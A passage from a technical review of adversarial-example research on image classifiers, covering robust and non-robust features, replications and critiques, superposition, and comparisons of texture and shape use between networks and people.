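| Non-robust set, standard training | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The network trained on the robust set was trained without adversarial examples, yet its accuracy under attack was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for the standard network. The gap remained under attacks of up to 2,500 steps. Results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the model used to build the set, so the altered images did not simply encode one network's weights.

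But the new network is much less robust than the model that supplied its training images. Against attacks within the smaller budget, such a network kept 77% accuracy on its own training images, 62% on test images altered in the same way, and 48% on ordinary test images. Much of the robustness therefore did not carry over to new, unaltered images. The experiment cannot show how robust a network would be if its training images contained no non-robust features.

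VanHoudnos (2019), in the slides *Journal Club Discussion*, objected to the conclusion that the fragility comes from the data. He observed that the robust and non-robust sets derive from the same photographs and differ only in how the model used to build them was trained, and he concluded that the fragility is a property of the loss that training minimizes. The observation is correct, but the conclusion goes too far, because the same loss gave a very fragile network on the original photographs and a less fragile one on the robust set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), from the original team, replied to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the dataset plays a role but not an exclusive one. The fragility seems to need both brittle patterns in the data and a loss that rewards their use.

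### Keeping only the brittle patterns

The better-known experiment does the reverse. Ilyas and colleagues took a standard model and a training photograph x, chose a target class t, and used projected gradient descent (PGD) to find the image with the lowest loss for t within a small distance of x:

x_adv = arg min over ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε of L(x′, t).

They stored this image with the label t. The L2 norm of the change was limited to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine kinds of animal. At either limit, a change spread evenly over the image moves each colour value by only about 2 steps out of 255. A person looking through the new training set would see ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

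They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, t is a random class, so what a person sees in the picture doesn't help predict its label. In the fixed-target set, t is always the next class on the list, so every bird has the label "cat" and every cat the label "deer". What a person sees then predicts the label perfectly, even though the label is wrong.

They trained a new network on each set and tested it on unmodified photographs with their true labels. The accuracies, in percent, were:

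| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random-target | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Fixed-target | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. In the fixed-target training set, every cat was labelled "deer". If the network trained on it had learned what a person sees in the pictures, it would have labelled the test cats "deer" and scored close to zero.

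This result is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations only exploit accidents of one network. Suppose the original network gave a large weight to a pattern unrelated to real cats. An attack aimed at "cat" would add that pattern, and a new network trained on the attacked images would learn it but fail the test on ordinary photographs, where the pattern is no help. The new network did not fail, so at least some of what the attack added must also occur in real photographs of cats.

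Dogs make up 118 of the 203 classes in restricted ImageNet, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if each class supplies the same number of test images. This makes the 64.4% score less impressive than it looks. However, few images in the fixed-target set are labelled "dog", so training on that set did little to bias the network towards that answer.

### Why fixed targets make a harder test

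A small perturbation can also strengthen a feature that people use. Engstrom and colleagues gave the example of a visible feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can change by at most 0.1.

In a random-target set, half of the images labelled "cat" show dogs, so before the attack the feature averages zero under either label. The attack moves it slightly towards the label, to an average of +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". A network that learns this small difference could classify real cats and dogs correctly without using any non-robust feature.

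In a fixed-target set, every cat has the label "dog" and a feature value of +0.9, while every dog has the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. The attack is too weak to reverse the sign. A network that learns from this feature will misclassify every real cat and dog, so visible features can only lower its score.

Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt both sets using an adversarially trained model to choose the perturbations. Small changes seldom alter such a model's answer, so these perturbations should contain few non-robust features of the target class. Test accuracy fell to 25.2% for random targets and 5.8% for fixed targets. The network trained on the fixed-target set gave the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, to 65.5% of test images, so it had instead learned the labels from what people see. The network trained on the fixed-target set with the standard model's perturbations gave the true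 label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to 16.2%. It had relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects, even though both predicted its training labels.

### Learning and transfer

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same brittle features. They used a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to make a fixed-target set, and trained five network architectures on it. They separately trained each architecture on ordinary images and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it.

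The architectures that learned more from the fixed-target set were also fooled more often by the transferred attacks. The same pattern held for a stricter measure of transfer, which counted an attack only if the second network gave the exact label the attacker wanted. This would be expected if both results depend on how readily an architecture learns the ResNet-50's features. But five architectures are too few to rule out other explanations, such as some architectures being better at learning from any difficult dataset.

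### Replications and objections

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with the authors' replies. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each reproduced the mislabelled-image experiments with their own code, despite initial scepticism, and that no attempt at replication had failed. The disagreement was over what the results meant. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, for example, saw non-robust features as a special case of the superficial correlations that also cause failures under distribution shift.

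Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the new networks' accuracy could come from robust features. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, whose robustness he could verify mathematically, and trained a linear model on those features alone. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images when trained on the random-target set and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-target set.

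Goh compared the 23.5% with 88%, which is the total for restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak may be a larger part of the result than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, since more complex robust features could leak too. The authors replied that this concern was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-target set, and Goh agreed that the result there is better supported. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

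Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have no useful signal in them. A standard attack that tries to turn a dog into a plane might make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid adding such features, he trained ten more networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. At each step, his attack changes the image in the direction

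−( ∇ₓL(f, x, t) + average over i of ∇ₓL(fᵢ, x, y) ),

where f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, t is the wrong label and y the correct one. This pushes f towards the wrong label while keeping the others on the correct one, so it discourages any change that would look like a plane to networks in general.

With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Nakkiran got these results, in percent:

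| Measure | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the original network | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy after fixed-target training, true labels | 23.7 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy after fixed-target training, shifted labels | 40.4 | 75.9 |

Both attacks nearly always fool the network they were made for. But Nakkiran's examples hardly ever fool another network, and a network trained on them learns only to match what the images visibly show to the shifted labels. His L2 attack gave similar results. Its examples fooled another network 1.7% of the time, and a network trained on them was 2.8% accurate on the true labels, compared with 82.5% and 33.2% for the standard attack.

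Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought Nakkiran's examples supported their account of transfer, because the examples did not transfer and a new network learned nothing from them. When they added Nakkiran's set to their plot of learning against transfer, it fell on the existing trend line.

Both points are fair, but the result still limits claim 1, that the fragility comes from predictive but brittle patterns. A network could lose all its non-robust features and still be vulnerable to attacks like Nakkiran's, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* later called "adversarial bugs". Nakkiran needed ten extra networks to keep useful features out of his perturbations, which suggests that standard attacks tend to include such features. His experiment does not measure which kind of adversarial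 example is usually closer to an ordinary photograph.

Nakkiran's replication also weakens one of the original paper's arguments, that a small leak of non-robust features could not explain its results because a network given only a faint signal would still mostly follow the visible content. In the original experiment, the network's predictions did follow the non-robust signal more often than the visible content, by 43.7% to 16.2%. But in Nakkiran's L-infinity replication with standard PGD, they followed the visible content more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. In his L2 version, with a budget five times the original, they followed the non-robust signal more often by only 33.2% to 27.3%. All three versions contain a useful non-robust signal, but whether a network follows it more than the visible content depends on details of the attack and training.

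### Is it just copying the first network?

Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a network can learn from mislabelled images without the perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave it 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label the 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, with the labels it had given them. A new network trained only on these images and labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

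Wallace explained this as a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. The wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them. He also ran a digit classifier on pictures of clothes, so that a dress might get the label "8", and trained a new network on the pictures with those labels. The new network classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly.

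The authors accepted the comparison but drew a different conclusion. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse in a field a frog. A second network trained on that error would also learn to associate green with frogs, which is often right. In their view, this is distillation of features, and it works only if the features are useful on real images. They pointed out that Nakkiran's examples are also images labelled with a network's own wrong answers, yet a new network learned nothing useful from them.

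That reply explains why the signal has to be real, but Wallace's result means that high accuracy after training on wrong labels is not enough to show that a network uses brittle patterns. The network may instead use a visible, spurious feature such as a green background. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, the evidence for brittleness is that the only useful signal in the fixed-target set came from changes of about 2 steps out of 255.

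### Fragility without brittle data, and the trouble with the definition

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which the fragility comes entirely from training. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or +1 plus random noise of up to 0.1. He gave 10% of the images the wrong label. Overall brightness separates the two classes so well that a simple linear classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.9.

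He trained a deep network on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, but further training forced it to memorize the wrong labels, which required giving opposite answers to images that differ only in their noise.

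Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as a demonstration that overfitting can cause fragility. They noted that the network stays robust when no labels are wrong, so the data still matter. But the data play a quite different role than in their own account, because the squares contain no brittle pattern that predicts the label. The experiment shows that memorization can be enough to cause fragility, but not how much it contributes on photographs.

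The squares also illustrate Nakkiran's criticism that the formal definition of a non-robust feature is "vacuous". Let f be the brightness of a square, which is useful and robust, and let f′ equal f on every image the dataset could produce and −f on every other image. The two functions are identical on ordinary data, so f′ is just as useful. But many pixels in a typical image are close to the limit of the noise, and a change of 0.01 can push one past it and reverse the sign of f′. By the definition, f′ is a useful non-robust feature, even though the data have no brittle direction. The same construction works for almost any dataset, so the existence of such features is not evidence about photographs in particular.

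Ilyas and colleagues had conceded in the paper that their definition of a non-robust feature may not match the intuitive idea of one. Their defence is that the experiment is stricter than the definition. For example, attacking one of the mixed features that Goh described flips only the fragile, useless part, while the robust part still indicates the original class. A network trained on the fixed-target set would learn to link the robust part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images.

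The same defence seems to work against f′. If someone perturbed the squares to flip f′ and relabelled them, a new network trained on them would learn from black squares labelled "white", which wouldn't help it classify ordinary squares. The case for non-robust features in photographs therefore rests on the 43.7% result and its controls, and the definition adds little.

### How far the signal carries

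An attacker who can tamper with training data could exploit this signal. Nakkiran pointed out that if the attacker perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image within the L2 budget of 0.5 but kept the correct labels, the original figures imply that the resulting network would give a shifted label to 43.7% of ordinary images, calling cats birds and dogs deer. Anyone who checked the training images and labels by eye would find nothing wrong.

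Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found similar signals in medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, they repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of images and reached, for example, 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would score 11%. These experiments all used networks trained on labelled images, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether the features are useful for other kinds of learning.

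A feature that helps on average can still mislead a classifier on a particular photograph. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a standard network was wrong and an adversarially trained one was right on 4.28% of unmodified ImageNet photographs. Removing fine detail corrected the standard network's answer on 31.8% of those photographs. Only the standard network was right on another 10% of ImageNet, so its non-robust features probably help more often than they hurt.

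The mislabelled-image experiments do not show how much an ordinary network relies on the signal when it can also learn from correctly labelled pictures. They also do not test claim 2, that people do not use these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues inferred this because people still recognize the original object.

The 2019 work offers slight evidence against claim 3, that natural shifts disturb the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10. The network trained on the fixed-target set scored 44%, about the same as on the original test images, and the one trained on the random-target set fell from 63.3% to 55%. Both scores were higher than the usual relationship between scores on the two test sets would predict. If natural changes easily destroyed the signal, both scores should have fallen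 towards 10%.

CIFAR-10.1 is a mild shift, and a change from desert to snow could reduce accuracy more. Mouton and colleagues found that the performance of networks trained only on the non-robust signal fell to just above chance on most of their medical datasets under noise, blur and other common corruptions. They did not test natural shifts, such as images from other hospitals or scanners.

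## Later tests and rival causes inside the model

The fixed-target experiment showed that small perturbations can carry a signal that helps a new network classify ordinary photographs. It did not establish whether networks that learn in other ways would use the same signal, or how many adversarial examples depend on it. Later researchers tested both questions, and some also proposed that part of the fragility comes from how a network stores what it has learned rather than from patterns in the photographs.

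### Other ways of learning

Ilyas and colleagues extracted non-robust features from networks trained by supervised learning, meaning on labelled images, and tested them on networks trained the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues objected that this test is too easy, because a network will learn to use even a meaningless mark if someone adds it to every training picture of a cat. They argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn by other methods.

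The experimenters tried three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one picture and different outputs for different pictures. Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Each method produces an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers. To measure what each encoder had learned about the classes, the experimenters froze it and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using labels.

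Let U(g, T) be that classifier's test accuracy when method T learns only from images built to contain the features g, and U(T) its accuracy when T learns from ordinary images. The relative usefulness of g is

RU(g, T) = U(g, T) / U(T),

and the worst-case score is the lowest RU across all four methods, counting supervised learning. Dividing by U(T) means that a method which does badly on every kind of image doesn't drag the score down. The worst-case scores were:

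| Dataset | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The non-robust features of Tiny-ImageNet scored 0.645 under supervised learning alone, so most of their usefulness disappeared when the training method changed. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that depend on one training method.

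The non-robust features still carried some information. Guessing on Tiny-ImageNet is right 0.5% of the time, so a score of 0.134 beats guessing as long as the same method gets more than 3.7% from ordinary images. The comparison also favours the robust features. Li and colleagues let the pixels change without limit when they built the robust images, but held the changes in the non-robust images to an L2 length of 0.5. Spread evenly over a Tiny-ImageNet picture, that changes each pixel value by about 1 step out of 255. Training a network to fill in missing patches, without labels, does little to make it represent such a faint pattern, so a low score may partly reflect the signal's faintness.

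Another of their results is harder to explain by faintness. They extracted non-robust features from a contrastive model and trained a supervised network on them. Although this network had labels throughout training, it reached 22.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.80% for a contrastive encoder trained on the same images.

Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods. An attack on the contrastive training loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, while an attack on the ordinary classification loss lowered it to 0.78%. Some of that gap came from the design of the attack, since a simplified version of the contrastive attack lowered accuracy to 33.20%.

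These results narrow claim 1, that the fragility comes from predictive but brittle patterns in the data. Photographs may contain many such patterns, and the training method affects which ones a network learns. Two drone classifiers could therefore have different weaknesses even if they were trained on the same photographs.

### How many attacks use shared features

Nakkiran's 2019 experiment did not show how often an ordinary attack produces "bugs", adversarial examples that fool one network and teach others nothing. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues measured this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' output probabilities, written f̃. For an image x with label y, and an adversarial version x′ that the attacked network labels t, their score is

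JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / ρ(y, t).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divisor ρ(y, t) is the average distance between an ordinary image labelled y and one labelled t. If an attack turns "cat" into "dog", a score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' outputs as much as swapping the cat photograph for a dog photograph would. A score near 0 means that their outputs hardly changed, so the attack exploited a quirk of one network's weights.

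They attacked a standard ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and scored only the attacks that succeeded. The results, in percent, were:

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With perturbations limited to 1/255, most successful attacks were bugs. This suggests that the adversarial example nearest to a photograph is often a bug, which Nakkiran's experiment could not establish. At 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, nearly every successful attack also changed the outputs of the other networks.

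Any perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so bugs do not vanish at larger budgets, despite the 0.2%. But projected gradient descent keeps lowering the loss after the label has flipped, and the features that networks share strongly affect the loss. The table therefore covers only what a standard attack finds, and an attacker could use other perturbations.

Simple image changes also easily undo adversarial examples that exploit bugs. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes of the kind they had used in training. The classifier still gave ordinary adversarial examples the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. For examples made by Nakkiran's method, it gave the attacker's label only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. Such examples would probably be unreliable for an attacker whose target sees them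 through a moving camera.

Sharpness-aware minimization provides the best evidence that the two weaknesses are separate, because it affects only one of them. It trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights move slightly in the worst direction. Against perturbations of 1/255, it raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average L-infinity change needed to alter the shared features stayed at 0.013, or about 3/255. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051, or about 13/255.

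At a budget of 3/255, the network trained with sharpness-aware minimization kept only 7.5% accuracy, compared with 3.7% for the standard one. Removing most of the bugs therefore left it almost as fragile as the standard network at the budgets testers normally use. This supports claim 1 because it suggests that brittle features shared by many networks are enough to cause most of the measured fragility.

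That conclusion follows only if whatever several networks share comes from the data. The four extra networks had the same architecture and training procedure as the one under attack. If either gives every network the same internal weakness, the score will count that weakness as a feature of the data.

### Why robust images do not make a robust network

Crawford and colleagues also rebuilt the "robust" training set, in which only the features of an adversarially trained model should predict the label. A network trained on it in the standard way had 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained model. If the training set had contained only robust features, the network should have been much more robust.

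Li and colleagues had found a similar gap in 2023. Using AutoAttack at 4/255, they measured 12.37% accuracy for a supervised network trained on one robust set, and 0.23% for a contrastive encoder trained on another. They concluded that the data are not the only source of the fragility and that a defence must also address weaknesses in the model. Robustness also depended on details of training. Adding random flips and crops raised accuracy under L2 attack from 8.24% to 19.49%, but raised accuracy on unaltered images by only 4 percentage points.

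Crawford and colleagues disagreed that robust features leave some other weakness undefended. If the remaining weakness came from quirks in each model, most successful attacks on the network trained on robust images should be bugs, but at 8/255 only 9.6% of them scored below 0.10. They then used this network to build another "robust" set by the same procedure. Its images mostly looked like the random starting photographs, as they do when the procedure uses a standard network. Their explanation is that the network had again learned non-robust features, from images meant to exclude them. A robust pattern such as a cat's face can contain many smaller patterns, and a network trained in the standard way may recognize the face by those that a small perturbation can alter.

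The scores favour Crawford and colleagues' view that the remaining attacks are mostly not quirks of a single network. But their explanation weakens claim 1. If a network can learn brittle features from images built out of robust ones, the images alone do not determine whether its features are brittle. Crawford and colleagues accept this, writing that features depend on how a network processes its input. Li and colleagues' "model-level" weakness could include anything that all networks trained in a certain way share, so the two explanations are more similar than they first appear.

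### Brittle parts of visible patterns

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon had already tested whether robust and non-robust features are connected in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021). They distinguish non-robust features that respond to artefacts unrelated to anything visible from those that respond to a small part of a visible pattern, such as a cat's whiskers. They call the second kind "entangled" with robust features.

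To look for entangled features, researchers trained a network on a fixed-target set, so that only non-robust features could help it on ordinary photographs. They then tested it on photographs altered so that only a robust model's features predicted the correct label. If the network had learned only unrelated artefacts, it should have scored below chance, because its training images paired visible content with the wrong labels.

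On nine kinds of animal from ImageNet, the classifier scored between 21.8% and 24.4%, depending on the robustness of the model used to alter the photographs, compared with the 11.1% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Entangled features therefore seem to exist, but the CIFAR-10 result gives little reason to think that they account for most non-robust features.

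Springer and colleagues also predicted that attacks made on a slightly robust network would transfer better than attacks made on a standard one, because different networks share robust features more than brittle features. Attacks aimed at a chosen label were largely ineffective when made on a standard ResNet-50, but succeeded far more often when made on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an L2 budget of about 1/16.

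Entanglement bears on claim 2, that people do not use the brittle patterns. How a perturbation looks is weak evidence about whether people use the pattern it disturbs. Mouton and colleagues describe non-robust features as noise-like patterns that people generally cannot recognize in isolation. But a patch of whisker texture might also look like noise on its own, and a person may still use whiskers to recognize a cat.

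In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that the effect of fine detail on a network's label can depend on the larger shapes around it. They started from photographs that a standard network got wrong and a robust one got right, and transplanted the fine detail onto photographs that both networks got right. The transplanted detail produced the original wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When they took the original photographs apart and put them back together, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time.

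Which photographs caused these errors also depended on the network. Of the photographs that caused them in at least one of two different architectures, typically less than 15% caused them in both. Unrelated sets of the same size would overlap by about 2%, so the photographs themselves may play some part. Cropping 2% from the edges stopped 738 of one network's 2,140 photographs from causing these errors and made 873 others cause them. Some of this turnover probably comes from images near a decision boundary, where almost any change can flip the label. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each photograph contains a fixed misleading pattern that every standard network will use.

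### More features than dimensions

Another possible cause of this fragility is superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Here, a feature is a property such as "has wheels", which a network stores as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 outputs can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 100 features, some of their directions must overlap. The network can usually tolerate this because most features are absent from most pictures, so overlapping ones seldom occur together.

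When a layer stores more features than it has outputs, the features interfere, meaning that one partly activates another. The following example adapts one from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a layer with two outputs stores "tank" as (1, 0), "truck" as (0, 1) and "trees" as (0.71, −0.71). The network scores each feature by multiplying the layer's outputs by that feature's direction and adding the results. A picture of a truck produces the outputs (0, 1), so "tank" scores 0 and "truck" scores 1. If an attacker adds the "trees" pattern at strength 0.75, the outputs become (0.53, 0.47), and the network classifies the picture as a tank even though the added pattern doesn't resemble one.

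Another network might store "trees" as (0.71, 0.71). The same attack then gives (0.53, 1.53), and the answer is still "truck". So an attack can fail to transfer because two networks arrange the same features differently.

With three features, the attacker needs a large change. But if 100 features each overlapped with "tank" by 0.1, raising them all by 0.05 would raise the "tank" reading by 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the 2014 linear model, with stored features in place of pixels.

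Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data made the networks store more of them. Small perturbations generally did more damage to the output of networks that stored more features, although the damage dipped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training, in turn, made the networks store fewer features. These networks did not classify anything, so the damage took the form of inaccurate reconstructions rather than wrong labels.

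Nobody can directly count the features that a real image classifier stores, so Gorton and Lewis studied ResNet-18 indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time. It reconstructed outputs more accurately for classifiers with more adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351 autoencoder features on average, compared with 126 for ordinary images. An attack that works by slightly changing many overlapping features should produce this increase.

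Both findings have other possible explanations. The outputs of a robust classifier might vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not its features overlap. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests, so the features an autoencoder finds may not be the ones the classifier uses. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network, and so could not measure how much of its fragility superposition causes.

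Stevinson and colleagues found that fitting more classes into the same number of internal dimensions was enough to make a network fragile, even when nothing about the data was brittle. In their task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence, so they can recompute the correct label after any change. When the network had as many internal dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With only two dimensions, robust accuracy was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight.

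In the same task, attacks also transferred between networks. When the inputs were independent, each training run arranged the features differently, and only 5% of attacks worked on another network, compared with 98% when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement every time. Transfer therefore doesn't prove that two networks use the same brittle pattern in the data. This weakens one of Ilyas and colleagues' arguments, and means that Crawford and colleagues' score could reflect shared interference rather than shared features. The data still matter, because their correlations determine how the features are arranged.

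Stevinson and colleagues also found that the attacks on these small networks closely matched the direction their theory predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). This is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. In any linear network, the best L2 attack on the difference between two class scores follows the gradient of that difference, whether or not the features overlap. Projected gradient descent follows a closely related gradient, so we should expect a close match.

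They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. With 2 outputs in that layer, the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the new label, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 outputs, one for each class, the correlation was only 0.16. But the classifiers did not become much more robust, as these accuracies, in percent, show:

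| Outputs in the narrow layer | Unaltered images | Attacked, 2/255 | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 12.9 | 66.5 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 89.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the fragility does not come from a general lack of capacity. Giving each class its own dimension raised robust accuracy by only 2.3 points, which is also evidence against superposition in the last layer as the main cause. Overlap in earlier layers could still contribute. Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness takes the smallest change.

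The account of transfer may also not apply to stronger classifiers. Classifiers that started from a network pretrained on 14 million images reached close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the arrangement of their classes varied at random between training runs. If such networks share adversarial examples, there would have to be another explanation.

### What a cause inside the model would change

The more the fragility comes from the model, the less we can learn from a perturbation test about brittle patterns in the data. According to claim 3, natural shifts also disturb these patterns.

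Suppose two contractors train drone classifiers on the same desert photographs, but only one uses sharpness-aware minimization. Going by Crawford and colleagues' figures, that contractor's classifier might score 79.1% in a test with perturbations of size 1/255, and the other 66.5%. But the features they learned would be equally brittle, and if both classifiers associate tanks with sand, the higher score is no reason to expect fewer errors in snow.

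A perturbation test can also miss large differences between classifiers. From the narrowest to the widest version of Stevinson and colleagues' classifier, accuracy on common corruptions rose by 27 points, mostly in line with accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy hardly changed, because both versions were too fragile at 2/255 for the attack to reveal a difference.

Entanglement creates a different problem for claim 3. If a brittle feature responds to a small part of a visible pattern, snow that covers the whole pattern will remove both the brittle feature and the robust one. The natural shift would then disturb the same patterns as the attack, as claim 3 says. But it would also remove the robust features used by a classifier trained to resist small perturbations, so that classifier might do no better than a standard one.

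## Comparisons with human vision

The main evidence so far for claim 2, that people do not use the brittle patterns, is that people still recognize the object in a perturbed photograph, and this evidence is weak. Discussions of these patterns often confuse three statements. The first is that people cannot see a pattern, which a detection task can test. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), for example, describes a survey that asked 330 people to pick out perturbed photographs at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The second, which is claim 2, is that the pattern does not change people's answers, even if they can see it. A person can see the grain in an old photograph, for example, and ignore it. The third is that the pattern will not hold in new data, which has nothing to do with people. Suppose the drone's camera compresses its pictures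 in a way that leaves faint blocks around a tank's tracks. No analyst would notice the blocks, but they would help a classifier until someone replaced the camera. A desert background is just as unreliable, even though people can easily see it.

### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which an object's shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with elephant skin. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, were then the standard image classifiers.) People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories. The study's nine experiments involved 97 people in total. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for a ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for three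 other networks.

Texture may be enough for the task the networks learned. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right ImageNet class among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The patch-based network scored 10.0% on the repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape over texture 81% of the time, so the preference for texture depended heavily on the training data.

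The experiment shows a large gap between people and networks in how much weight they gave to different visible cues. People can see elephant skin, and they recognized nearly all the pictures that showed only texture. Replacing a cat's fur with elephant skin also changes the pixels far more than the usual perturbation budgets allow, so the skin is not a brittle pattern.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned even that. In the 2018 pictures, the texture filled the background as well as the object, and it often included pieces of outline. People also answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 photographs and showed them to 20 people for 200 milliseconds each. They disrupted shape by cutting a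 photograph into tiles and shuffling them, reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

| Viewer | 3×3 tiles shuffled | 6×6 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
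| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy when small tiles were out of place, which Burgert and colleagues interpret as reliance on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. But it also lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture, while people lost only 2%, so the 2018 finding holds in a milder form. Modern training methods close much of the gap, although some may include image alterations that resemble these tests. Networks trained on overhead photographs relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, so the drone's classifier might be less like a person than the table suggests.

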